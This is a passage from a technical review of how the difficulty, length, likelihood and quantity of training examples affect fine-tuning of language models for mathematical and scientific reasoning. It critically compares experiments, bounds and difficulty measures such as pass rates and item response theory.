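They were first puzzled when they sorted datasets by solution length and found that the medium third of one dataset and the easy third of another gave the best scores. The table also includes OpenScience, a science dataset, and shows accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

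| Dataset | Test | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math (94,000 examples) | MATH500 | 61.1 | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| OpenMath (200,000) | MATH500 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 69.0 |
| OpenScience (200,000) | MMLU | 53.4 | 53.0 | 41.2 |

Data size alone can't explain this table. If harder problems work better with more data, as Liu and colleagues argue, the best third of OpenMath should be harder than the best third of OpenR1-Math, which is less than half its size. The table shows the reverse. One possible reason is that "easy" is relative to each dataset, so the easy third of one may have longer solutions than the easy third of another.

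Comparing different amounts of data from the same source avoids this problem. Liu and colleagues first did this with OpenR1-Math, leaving out either the longest or the shortest tenth of the examples. Leaving out the longest tenth raised the MATH500 score when the training set was small and lowered it when the set was large. Leaving out the shortest tenth made little difference with small sets but raised the score with large ones.

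### Seven lengths and eight sizes

For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues sorted OpenMath solutions into seven ranges of length, from under 1,000 tokens to between 16,000 and 20,000. From each range they drew eight training sets, doubling in size from 1,000 to 128,000 examples. They used the resulting 56 sets to train two base models, Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and measured the change in average accuracy on MATH500, AIME 2024 and Minerva.

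For a fixed number of examples, accuracy rose with solution length up to a point and then fell. The peak moved towards longer solutions as the number of examples grew. For a fixed length, more examples raised accuracy until the gains levelled off, which happened sooner for short solutions. The larger model benefited from a wider range of lengths than the smaller one.

Length is a questionable measure of difficulty, so they repeated the experiment with two others. One was how improbable the solution's tokens were, on average, under the base model. The other was how often a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, failed to solve the problem. With few training examples, training worked best on problems the larger model failed less than a quarter of the time. With many, it worked best on problems that model failed between a quarter and half of the time, which still excludes the hardest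 problems. The general pattern was the same with Llama-3.2-3B and with science questions.

The agreement between measures makes it less likely that the pattern is an artefact of length. But the main grid compares equal numbers of examples, and a thousand examples from the longest range contain at least 16 times as much text as a thousand from the shortest. A developer who pays by the token would need to convert examples to tokens before using the grid to plan spending, because the same budget might buy either 128,000 short solutions or at most 8,000 long ones.

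The effect of more data is also hard to separate from the effect of more training, because each run went through its training set once, in batches of 64. A set of 1,000 examples therefore gave the model about 16 updates, while a set of 128,000 gave it 2,000.

### More examples or more training

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, separated these two explanations by fixing the number of updates. They trained Olmo3-7B for 51,200 updates, each on one long solution. After one pass through 51,200 solutions, the model averaged 17% on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After 32 passes through 1,600 solutions, it averaged 39%.

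Much of that gain came from models learning to finish their answers within the 30,000-token limit. They did so 24% of the time after one training pass, compared with about 89% after 32 passes.

This suggests another explanation for part of Liu and colleagues' grid. Small sets of very long solutions may have worked badly because a few dozen updates didn't teach the model to finish a long chain of thought. If so, training on the same small set many times might have raised the best difficulty without any new data.

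The number of examples still matters when a model trains on them repeatedly. In another of Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, 16 passes through 1,600 solutions gave 35.5%, while 32 passes through 800 gave 30.1%, with the same number of updates. Too much repetition also harmed a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, whose average fell from 29.1% after eight passes to 12.4% after 128. A model seems to need enough repetition to learn the form of a long solution and enough variety to learn more than the examples themselves.

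### Problems with a set number of operations

Liu and colleagues got cleaner evidence from iGSM, a program that generates school-style word problems with a chosen number of arithmetic operations. In one example, a backpack contains 7 calculators, and a second bag contains 8 times as many. The number of hole punchers in a rucksack is 22 times the total number of calculators in those two bags. The problem also includes quantities that don't affect the answer. Numbers start again from 0 after 22, much as hours do on a clock, so 8 × 7 gives 10 instead of 56. The two bags therefore hold 17 calculators in total, and 22 × 17 gives 6 hole punchers in the rucksack.

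The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on problems with 2 to 6 operations and another on problems with 2 to 8, which produced two base models of the same size but different skill. They then fine-tuned copies of both models, training each copy on problems with one fixed number of operations, and tested every copy on 50 problems at each number of operations from 2 to 20.

1. At a fixed difficulty, more examples improved accuracy until it levelled off.
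2. With a fixed number of examples, accuracy rose with difficulty and then fell.
3. The best difficulty was higher when there were more examples.
4. The best difficulty was higher for the base model that had practised on longer problems.

Breaking the scores down by test difficulty showed two kinds of failure. When the training problems were easy, the model improved on easy test problems and got worse on harder ones. When the training problems were very hard and there were too few of them, it got worse at every level, including the one it had trained on. The training loss had stopped falling in all of these runs, so the model had fitted its examples, but what it learned from the very hard ones didn't work on new problems of the same kind.

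### The two gaps

Liu and colleagues attribute these failures to two gaps. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between a model's performance on its training examples and its performance on new problems of the same kind. It is large when the model has too few training examples. The *extrapolation gap* comes from differences in kind between the training problems and the test problems. A model trained only on six-operation problems may do well on new problems of that length and still fail on 20-operation problems.

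A theorem puts a limit on the combined effect. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training examples,

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{test}}]\le \mathbb{E}[\hat R_S]+C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{train}}\|\pi_{\text{pre}})+\ln\frac1\delta+\frac52\ln n+8}{2n-1}}+C\cdot\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal D_{\text{test}},\mathcal D_{\text{train}}).$$

The left side is the model's expected loss on test problems. This loss is the average negative log-probability per token, which SFT minimises. The first term on the right is the model's loss on the $n$ training examples.

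The second term is an upper bound on the generalisation gap. $C$ is the largest loss that any example can have. Because pretraining and fine-tuning involve randomness, the theorem treats the base model and the fine-tuned model as random draws from two distributions. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{train}}\|\pi_{\text{pre}})$ measures how far the distribution of fine-tuned models departs from the distribution of base models. Roughly, it is larger when fine-tuning has to change the model more. If this divergence stays the same, the whole term shrinks approximately in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

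The third term bounds the extrapolation gap. $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of test and training problems, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The third term doesn't include the number of examples.

Liu and colleagues explain the four patterns by supposing that harder training problems require larger changes to the model, which widens the first gap, and resemble hard test problems more closely, which narrows the second. On this account, more data shrinks the first gap, so harder problems can be used without making it too wide. A stronger base model has the same effect because it needs to change less.

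The theorem doesn't imply either supposition. It would still hold if hard problems required smaller changes than easy ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the first gap and call their use of the bound interpretive.

An invented example shows how much depends on the assumption. Let difficulty $d$ run from 0 to 10, let the generalisation gap be $5d^2/\sqrt n$, and let the extrapolation gap be $10-d$. The table gives the two gaps and their sum.

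| Difficulty | 2,500 examples | 6,400 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 + 8 = 8.40 | 0.25 + 8 = 8.25 |
| 5 | 2.50 + 5 = **7.50** | 1.56 + 5 = 6.56 |
| 8 | 6.40 + 2 = 8.40 | 4.00 + 2 = **6.00** |

The sum is smallest where one more unit of difficulty adds as much to the first gap as it takes from the second. That happens when $10d/\sqrt n=1$, so the best difficulty is $\sqrt n/10$, which is 5 for 2,500 examples and 8 for 6,400. For a stronger model, the coefficient in the first gap might be 4 instead of 5, and the best difficulty with 2,500 examples would rise to 6.25. But if the first gap were $50/\sqrt n$ at every difficulty, the hardest problems would be best for any amount of data.

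### Where the theorem and the experiments part

A more basic problem with the extrapolation term is that it can't explain why the iGSM models trained on six and 14 operations failed in different ways, because it is the same for both. Each model trained on problems with a single number of operations, while the test covered every number from 2 to 20 equally. Training and test therefore shared only one of 19 levels, so the total variation distance was 18/19, or about 0.95, for every model.

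The informal idea may still be right. Problems with 14 operations are closer in length to 16-operation problems than six-operation problems are, and the smaller increase is plausibly easier for a model to handle. Total variation ignores this kind of closeness because it measures only how much two sets overlap. A theorem supporting the explanation would need a measure of distance that accounts for the problems' structure.

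The bound also limits loss, while the experiments measure accuracy, and one can worsen while the other improves. When Kopiczko and colleagues repeated their examples, loss on held-out solutions rose substantially, which usually indicates a widening generalisation gap, yet test accuracy improved. A model can assign a low probability to another model's wording and still get the answer right. The two gaps are therefore useful for sorting the failures in the iGSM results, but the theorem gives them little additional support.

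### Giving less weight to surprising tokens

If hard examples do harm by forcing large changes, a training method that limits those changes should make difficulty matter less. Liu and colleagues tested this with Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), a variant of SFT that Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) introduced in *On the Generalization of SFT*. It multiplies the loss on each token by the probability $p_t$ that the model currently gives that token:

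$$-\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\log p_t.$$

The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ means that training treats the multiplier as a fixed number. A token with probability 0.9 keeps 90% of its weight, while one with probability 0.01 keeps 1%. Ordinary SFT changes the model most on tokens to which it assigns low probability, and Wu and colleagues argue that this makes training unstable and causes the model to overfit to rare details of the examples.

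On the iGSM problems, DFT was less sensitive to difficulty than SFT and did better when the training problems were hard and few. But it levelled off sooner, and SFT overtook it once there was enough data. The two-gap account predicts this, since DFT's smaller changes to the model limit the harm from a poor sample but also limit how much the model can learn from a good one.

The comparison changed both the method and the learning rate, which was five times as high for SFT as for DFT. A lower rate also makes smaller changes to a model, so it could produce some of DFT's advantage with scarce data and its early levelling-off. Running SFT at the lower rate would show how much of the difference comes from the weighting.

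*Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers another reason why DFT might stop improving. Suppose that at some point in a solution, 60% of the training examples continue with one token and 40% with another. SFT moves the model towards those proportions. DFT gives more weight to the likelier token, so over time its probability rises towards 100%. This is harmless if the two tokens are synonyms, but not if the less common one begins a step that some problems need.

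Which method is better doesn't depend on the number of examples alone. Wu and colleagues trained on 100,000 competition and school problems, and DFT still won by a wide margin. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 31.6% on five mathematics tests after DFT and 18.0% after SFT, compared with 15.9% before training. For LLaMA-3.2-3B, which started at 1.2%, the scores were only 4.7% and 3.2%. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence on the base model across seven subject areas. Methods that give less weight to unlikely tokens did better than ordinary SFT where the model was already strong, but worse where it was weak. That makes sense if unlikely tokens are often noise for a model that is strong in the subject, but often contain information that a weak model hasn't learned.

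### Unlikely solutions to the same problems

A solution can be unlikely without the problem being hard. A model that always solves quadratic equations by factorising may give a low probability to a solution that completes the square, even if the equation is trivial. Liu and colleagues sort examples by how improbable the solution is, so they may be sorting partly by the style of the solution.

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, kept the problems fixed and varied the solutions. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma-3-27B, solved the same 12,000 problems from MATH. For each problem, one training set used the solution that was most likely under the model being trained, and another used the least likely. The researchers fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on each set for five epochs (passes through the data), testing them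 four times per epoch. The table gives the best MATH500 score in percent.

| Base model | Likely, first epoch | Unlikely, first epoch | Likely, five epochs | Unlikely, five epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.6 | 41.8 | 57.6 | 44.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 66.4 | 52.2 | 67.2 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2 | 66.0 | 78.8 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 78.8 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 93.0 |

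Likely solutions were better for every model at first. They stayed better for the three smaller models, while unlikely solutions eventually pulled slightly ahead for the two larger ones. (The paper's summary gives Qwen3-8B 89.2% for likely and 91.6% for unlikely solutions after one epoch, but its detailed results show that the two columns are the wrong way round.)

A one-point lead on MATH500 is only five problems, so the average over all ten of the paper's tests is better evidence. For Qwen3-8B, unlikely solutions were ahead at every check from the middle of the third epoch onwards. The paper reports best averages of 70.7% for unlikely solutions and 66.6% for likely ones, but the ten scores it lists for the 70.7% figure average 68.8%, so the lead is closer to two points than four. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the best averages were 46.2% for unlikely solutions and 45.4% for likely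 ones, and unlikely solutions were ahead at only five of the 20 checks.

Dang and colleagues explain the difference by capacity, meaning how much a model of a given size can represent. Their theorem covers a very simple learner whose knowledge is a list of weights. Suppose the teacher's weights are (3, 4, 5), the student starts at (0, 0, 0), and the training data reveal only the first two weights. A student that can adjust all three ends at (3, 4, 0), while one that can adjust only the first ends at (3, 0, 0), however long it trains. The theorem doesn't involve how likely a solution is, so its link to the experiment is an interpretation, as with Liu and colleagues' bound. The interpretation assumes that unlikely solutions reveal more of what the student lacks.

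The Llama results suggest that size and skill may have separate effects. Unlikely solutions had a small advantage for Llama-3.1-8B, which reached about 51% on MATH500, but not for Qwen3-4B, which reached 79%. If that holds up, "stronger" in this experiment means having more parameters rather than being better at mathematics. In the iGSM experiment, the two base models had the same number of parameters and differed only in their training.

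The way solutions were selected makes the result harder to interpret. The probability of a whole solution falls with every added token, so the least likely solution tends to be the longer one. Qwen models also probably assign higher probability to the Qwen teacher's solutions than to Gemma's, in which case the experiment partly compares two teachers.

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared many more teachers in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* They had eleven models solve the same 5,000 problems, then trained five base models on each teacher's solutions. Qwen2.5-7B did best when trained on moderately surprising solutions. It scored 52.0% with solutions whose average surprisal (negative log-probability per token) was 0.65, compared with 47.6% at 0.55 and 42.7% at 1.36. This pattern resembles Liu and colleagues' peak at medium difficulty, but here every teacher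 solved the same problems. A peak in the middle can therefore come from how well the solutions fit the model, even when the problems stay the same.

### Long solutions and small models

Solution length can produce the same interaction between the amount of data and model strength. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned nine models on samples of OpenR1-Math with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The samples ranged from 8,000 to 220,000 examples and were drawn at random, so the mix of problems stayed about the same.

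With 8,000 examples, even Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fell from 50% to 45% on a combination of three mathematics tests. It scored well above 50% with 16,000 examples and reached 66% with 32,000. The 1.5-billion-parameter version needed 32,000 examples to score slightly above its starting point. The 0.5-billion-parameter version never regained its starting score of 14%, and scored 11% after 220,000 examples. Larger models therefore needed less data to benefit from difficult examples, as Liu and colleagues would predict.

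Luo and colleagues suggest that models learn the style of long reasoning before they learn to reason effectively. After training on 8,000 examples, the Qwen models reconsidered a step in about 75% of their answers, up from under 5%. On a separate test of plain arithmetic, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, while its accuracy fell by 30%. In the answers the researchers examined, a model trained on 8,000 examples often wrote "wait" and restated equations but repeated similar mistakes, while one trained on 64,000 checked its steps more effectively.

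These results are a reason not to mistake good form for good reasoning. They also suggest that small models trained on hard problems may struggle with the long solutions as much as with the problems. This could explain why some did slightly worse with MathSmith's problems than with rival datasets. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) supports this reading. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored over 10 points lower on MATH when trained on long solutions than on short ones, while a 32-billion-parameter model improved by about 15 points with long solutions.

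Muennighoff and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both succeeded with small datasets, which fits the same pattern because both used a 32-billion-parameter model. Repetition may also explain their success. According to Kopiczko and colleagues, the first group trained on its examples five times and the second 15 times.

### Finding the best difficulty

If the best difficulty varies, developers need a way to find it. Liu and colleagues say that a simple fitted curve can approximate it for their synthetic problems, but they offer no efficient method for real data. Their own grid took 56 training runs for each base model. A developer could first try a few levels on a small sample, but according to Liu and colleagues, the best level for a small sample is too easy for the full set.

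Yang and colleagues' rank-surprisal ratio takes less compute to choose between solutions, because it needs only one pass of each solution through the base model and no training. The researchers record each token's surprisal and its rank, which is 1 for the model's most likely token and 2 for the next, then divide the solution's total rank by its total surprisal. For example, a token with a probability of 5% has a surprisal of about 3, so its ratio is 0.67 if it ranks second and 5 if it ranks fifteenth. Low values are better because they pick out steps that the model is unlikely to produce but already ranks high.

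Across the five base models, this ratio predicted which teacher's solutions would work best, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. However, it compares solutions from different teachers and doesn't show how hard the problems should be.

### What a narrow gap says about abstraction

The two gaps measure how well training prepares a model for a test, not whether the model reasons. If a developer trains a model on iGSM problems with every number of operations from 2 to 20 and tests it on the same range, the extrapolation gap disappears because the training and test problems have the same distribution. The model could have learned a general procedure or a separate solution template for each common arrangement of quantities. With enough examples, the generalisation gap would also be small in either case.

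A model can also do well on test problems that are far from its training problems. If it learned from six-operation problems to trace each quantity back to its sources, it could also solve problems with 20 operations. The third term of the bound would be just as large for this model as for one that had learned nothing general, because the term depends only on the training and test problems.

Liu and colleagues' scores by number of operations are more informative. Models trained on easy problems did worse than the base model on longer ones. The buildup of small errors over a long solution can't fully explain this, because the base model had to carry out the same steps. Training must have weakened an ability that worked over a wider range of lengths. The model may, for instance, have learned to stop after about six operations. That would be a literal solution template, and it supports the concern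 that easy problems alone teach narrow habits.

The gains from hard problems are less conclusive. With enough data, training on longer problems improved accuracy on other long problems, but those test problems were also closer to the training set. All the problems came from the same generator and shared the same sentence patterns and solution format. Rewording the test problems while keeping their length and structure would show whether the models trained at the best difficulty had also learned a procedure that doesn't depend on the wording.

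## Do the studies mean the same thing by difficulty?

Liu and colleagues mostly sorted problems by solution length, Pikus and colleagues by how often a model solved them, and Hase and colleagues by seven measures, including school grade. A problem can be hard by one standard and easy by another, so studies with conflicting findings about "hard problems" may have used different kinds of problems for training.

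| Measure | What it records | Used by | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| School grade or expert rating | When pupils meet the material, or how hard a specialist thinks it is | Hase and colleagues | Describes people, in only a few levels |
| Number of steps | Operations in a reference solution | Ran-Milo and colleagues | Treats all steps as equally hard |
| Solution length | Tokens or characters in a solution | Liu and colleagues | Depends on who wrote the solution |
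| Perplexity | How improbable a text is under a model | Liu and colleagues, as a check | Rises with unfamiliar wording |
| One model's pass rate | Share of sampled attempts that are correct | Pikus and colleagues | Changes with the model, the settings and luck |
| Another model's rating | A score from a model that reads the problem | Yang, Fan and colleagues | The rater may misjudge what a weaker model finds hard |
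| Item response theory (IRT) | An estimate from many models' answers | *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* | Describes a group of models, not the one in training |

### Human judgement and model judgement

Human difficulty ratings can be badly wrong about a single question. One third-grade science question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. The ball speeds up, but two models with about 70 billion parameters got this wrong. IRT places the question in the hardest tenth of its dataset, and an eighth-grade question about dams and sediment in the easiest tenth.

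On average, though, models do score lower on problems that humans label as harder. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) tested three small models on all five MATH levels, and their average accuracy fell from 67.1% at level 1 to 17.9% at level 5. On GSM8K, it fell from 91.2% for problems with one or two steps to 66.7% for those with seven or more.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal per token:

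$$\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\right).$$

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026) attributes perplexity to the model's expectations about words and syntax, so an easy sum in old-fashioned English could have a higher perplexity than a hard one in textbook style.

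Asking a strong model to rate problems is easy, but the model has to judge how hard they would be for a weaker solver. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models' difficulty ratings agreed more with one another but were no closer to what students found difficult. The models couldn't discount their own knowledge when rating. A strong model might misjudge difficulty for a small model in the same way, though the study compared ratings only with students.

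Models may nevertheless represent human difficulty internally. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear predictors on the internal activity of 60 models. The best predictor's ranking of competition problems correlated at 0.88 with a ranking based on human results. For GSM8K, where the reference ranking came from other models' results, the best correlation was 0.58. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models encode human difficulty better than model difficulty. But the two rankings cover different problems, and GSM8K's are all grade-school arithmetic, so the lower correlation may only reflect a narrower range of difficulty.

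### A pass rate is an estimate

Pass rates depend on the test conditions, although they seem to avoid these problems by measuring the model itself. When Lu and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's limit from 16,000 tokens per answer to 64,000, the share of problems they classed as hard fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. They also gave gpt-oss-120b 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano hadn't solved every time, and 32.3% of them moved between the categories of never, sometimes and always solved. Some would probably have moved if GPT-5-nano had tried them again.

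Measured pass rates depend heavily on luck when there are few attempts. A model with a true pass rate of 10% on a problem fails all five attempts with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%. Even with a true pass rate of 30%, it fails all five 17% of the time.

These errors can change the result of a training experiment. Suppose a dataset has 100 problems that a model solves 2% of the time, 300 that it solves 30% of the time, and 600 that it nearly always solves. In five attempts at each problem, the model would fail every time on about 90 of the hardest problems and 50 of the middle ones. A researcher who trained on these 140 "unsolved" problems would therefore include about 50 that are only moderately hard. With GRPO and groups of eight attempts, those 50 would at first supply more than three-quarters of the groups with mixed rewards. Pikus and colleagues ranked GSM8K problems using five attempts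 each, so moderately hard problems may explain some of the success of training on their hardest tenth.

More attempts per problem make the selection of hard problems more consistent, but slowly. Chakma and colleagues estimate that if they selected problems with pass rates of 10% or less twice, using eight attempts per problem each time, only 63% of the problems selected at least once would be selected both times. Reaching 80% would take about 40 attempts per problem. A model often fails all eight attempts at a problem with a 5% pass rate, yet *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) calculates that the model is almost certain to solve such a problem at least once in 256 attempts.

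Random sampling may also miss solutions that a model can reach in other ways. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave four models six attempts at each problem. Depending on the model, all six attempts failed on 5.1% to 8.3% of the GSM8K problems and 28.7% to 43.5% of the MATH problems. The researchers then ran each model six more times without randomness, once normally and five times with part of its internal activity replaced, such as by zeros or noise. At least one of these runs solved 10.3% to 22.9% of the previously unsolved problems. Six more ordinary attempts would have solved some of them too, and a model with altered activity isn't quite the same model. The result is best taken as another reason not to equate zero successes with inability.

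Giving a model more attempts at a problem does not correct the checker's errors. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on checking errors, rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer but on average reject 7% to 14% of correct ones, often because of notation or formatting. If a model always writes an answer in a form that the checker rejects, its measured pass rate is zero even if it solves the problem every time.

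### Item response theory

IRT comes from educational testing. It uses the answers of many test-takers, here language models, to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together. In the simplest version, the probability that model $j$ answers question $i$ correctly is

$$P_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b_i)}},$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the question's difficulty. For a model with ability 1:

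- a question of difficulty 0 gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, a 73% chance of success;
- a question of difficulty 3 gives $1/(1+e^{2})$, a 12% chance.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, prefer IRT to a question's average failure rate because difficulty should depend on how capable the failing models are. But if every model attempts every question, the simple IRT formula ranks questions only by how many models got them right. It gives the same difficulty to a question that only the strongest half of the models get right and one that only the weakest half get right, though the second probably has a wrong answer key.

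A more complex version multiplies $\theta_j-b_i$ by a number for each question, called its discrimination, which is high when strong models do much better on the question than weak ones. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found that many questions with low discrimination were mislabelled. Other versions allow for guessing, which matters in multiple-choice tests. The extra parameters can cause trouble because several combinations of values may fit the same answers. When Kordi and colleagues tried a four-parameter version for *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, it placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the scale, so they used the simple version instead.

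### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues studied how far the benefit of training at one difficulty level extends to others. They collected answers from thousands of models to six datasets on a public leaderboard, used IRT to estimate the difficulty of every question, and sorted each dataset's questions by difficulty into ten bins of equal size. They then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. They made five passes through each bin in batches of eight, which is the basis for the last column of the table.

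| Dataset | Questions | Models used for IRT | Questions per bin | Updates per training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 1,170 | 5,611 | 117 | 73 |
| BBH (assorted reasoning tasks) | 5,250 | 4,354 | 525 | 328 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 5,870 | 132 | 82 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 12,032 | 4,359 | 1,203 | 752 |
| MATH (level 5 only) | 1,324 | 4,437 | 132 | 83 |
| MuSR (puzzles in long stories) | 756 | 4,433 | 76 | 47 |

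The IRT rankings were very stable. Rankings based on a random quarter of the models correlated at 0.998 or higher with rankings based on all the models. Newer Qwen3 models, which were not used in the estimates, also did worse as the bins got harder.

Human measures of difficulty mostly did not match IRT difficulty. The correlation between answer length and IRT difficulty was 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro. The correlation between the number of steps and IRT difficulty was 0.49 on GSM8K and −0.08 on MATH. Kordi and colleagues conclude that human measures are poorly suited to studying language models.

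That conclusion is too strong for mathematics. Their MATH questions all come from level 5, so the data can't show whether the human-assigned levels track difficulty, and *When Correct Isn't Usable* suggests that they do. Steps are easier to count in GSM8K, where the solutions mark each calculation, than in MATH, where the count depends on how one divides up the text. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, so "answer length" there probably means the length of an option, which has little to do with the length of a worked solution.

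Training produced the largest gains in bins close to the training bin. The gains shrank with distance, and in distant bins accuracy could fall below the base model's. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on the easiest MMLU-Pro questions, did well on the next few bins but quickly got worse in the harder half. After training on the hardest BBH questions, it did worse on easy ones than before. On ARC, accuracy barely changed in any bin. On GSM8K, the gains spread moderately across bins for the Qwen models but hardly at all for the Llama models.

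Kordi et al. suggest that earlier studies, including those by Hase et al. and Pikus et al., overestimated how well training carries over between levels of difficulty.

### How much the ten bins prove

Most of the bins are small, with about 130 questions in a GSM8K bin, and Liu and colleagues found that training on a small amount of hard data works poorly even when the test questions are equally hard. The poor results from the hardest bins are therefore weak evidence about the effect of training on thousands of hard problems. Bin size can't be the whole explanation, since the MMLU-Pro bins are nine times as large and gains there also shrank as the gap between training and test difficulty grew.

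Kordi and colleagues also used a different kind of training from the studies under criticism. They used SFT, while Pikus and colleagues used reinforcement learning and Hase and colleagues mostly put examples in the prompt. In testing, Kordi and colleagues capped answers at 256 tokens, which is enough for most GSM8K problems but rules out the long chains of thought that Muennighoff and colleagues and Ye and colleagues taught with hard problems. In the ARC example in Kordi and colleagues' paper, the answer is a single letter, so training on it can't show a model how to reach that answer.

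On MATH, the source of the solutions changed along with the difficulty. Fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions lowered every model's score, so the researchers replaced them with correct solutions sampled from Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. The original solutions apparently stayed in place for problems that neither model solved during sampling. Those problems would mostly be in the hardest bins, so those bins would have contained more of the solutions that lowered scores.

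Nearby bins may also be similar in task as well as difficulty. BBH combines very different tasks, and if the models find one task easy, most of its questions will land in a few neighbouring bins. Training on one of those bins would then help with the next because the task is the same. One could rule this out by sorting each task's questions into their own ten bins.

Each setting had only one run, and a four-point change in a GSM8K bin corresponds to about five questions. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison because it recurs across models and datasets.

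Above all, training on one difficulty bin at a time doesn't show how well training on a mixture works. The paper sensibly recommends a range of difficulties in training data, but it didn't test one. Pei and colleagues tested a mixture, and adding simple problems to difficult ones raised scores on four of five tests.

### What else changes with difficulty

Choosing harder problems usually changes other things as well, and any of them could affect the result.

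When a stronger model is used to measure difficulty, problems with wrong answer keys can make up a larger share of those rated hardest. Suppose 20 problems out of 1,000 have wrong keys, and no model ever gives the wrong answers that match them. If a weak model also fails on 180 sound problems, a tenth of the problems it never solves have wrong keys. If a strong model fails on only ten sound problems, the share is two-thirds. In programming, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found that a task no attempt had solved was more likely than not to have a test that rejects correct solutions. But in GSM8K, Kordi and colleagues found only five wrong keys in the hardest bin, just under 4% of it.

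Wrong answer keys can produce effects that look like the harm from training on very hard problems. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a model trained on clean data averaged 1,343 tokens per answer on AIME problems, while models trained on noisy labels averaged over 300 fewer. With 50% noise, pass@k was also lower. Ordinary datasets have far lower error rates, but a selection of the hardest problems could have a much higher rate than the dataset it came from.

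Solutions to hard problems are longer and more likely to be wrong. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), the share of model-written proofs that were incorrect rose with problem difficulty.

A weak model can write solutions to easy problems, but hard problems often need a stronger one. If a researcher uses a stronger model as the teacher for harder problems, the student trained on them also learns from better explanations. Pei and colleagues avoided this by using one teacher for both simple and difficult problems.

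Hard problems can differ from easy ones in topic. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, accuracy on MATH was 60.4% for prealgebra and 15.7% for precalculus. Choosing the problems these models failed would therefore select a much larger share of the precalculus problems than of the prealgebra problems. Hard problems may also involve topics that were rare in the base model's earlier training, so a gain could come from learning new facts instead of a more general procedure.

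In generated problems such as iGSM's, the number of operations changes while the topic, answer keys and style of solution stay the same. Harder problems still have longer solutions, because each operation needs its own step.

### Choosing problems by their first tokens

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, looked for a way to find difficult training problems with less compute. Their main dataset, M23K, has 23,493 medical questions with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, then looked for a quantity that matched the ratings.

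The model's loss on the first 100 tokens of the solution matched the ratings best, and better than solution length did. The loss was measured after adding enough random noise to the model's parameters to double or triple it. DeepSeek-R1 typically begins by restating the problem, which takes 95 tokens on average, with a median of 54. Jin and colleagues argue that a model disturbed by noise can still predict the restatement of an easy problem but struggles with that of a hard one.

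This compares loss with another model's ratings, not with the number of mistakes anyone makes. It also averages the loss at each of the five rating levels, which hides how much individual questions vary. A high loss on a restatement might reflect an unusual patient history or unfamiliar words more than difficult reasoning.

The researchers then used this loss in a longer procedure to choose 1,000 training examples.

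1. They divide the questions from each source into two groups by their loss on the first 100 tokens and discard the easier group.
2. They take more examples from the sources with higher losses.
3. They group the remaining solutions by their loss on the first 1,000 tokens at several disturbed versions of the model, so that the selection is varied.
4. Within each group, they pick the solutions whose loss rises most as the disturbance grows.

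They compared their method with m1K, a set of 1,000 examples that others had chosen partly with model-based filters for difficulty and variety, but they didn't train on a set chosen by length. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Selection | Qwen2.5-7B, ten medical tests | Llama-3.1-8B, ten medical tests | Qwen2.5-7B, four mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 55.1 | 54.7 | 43.1 |
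| Model-based filters (m1K) | 56.6 | 53.1 | – |
| Medium perplexity | 55.4 | 55.1 | 39.0 |
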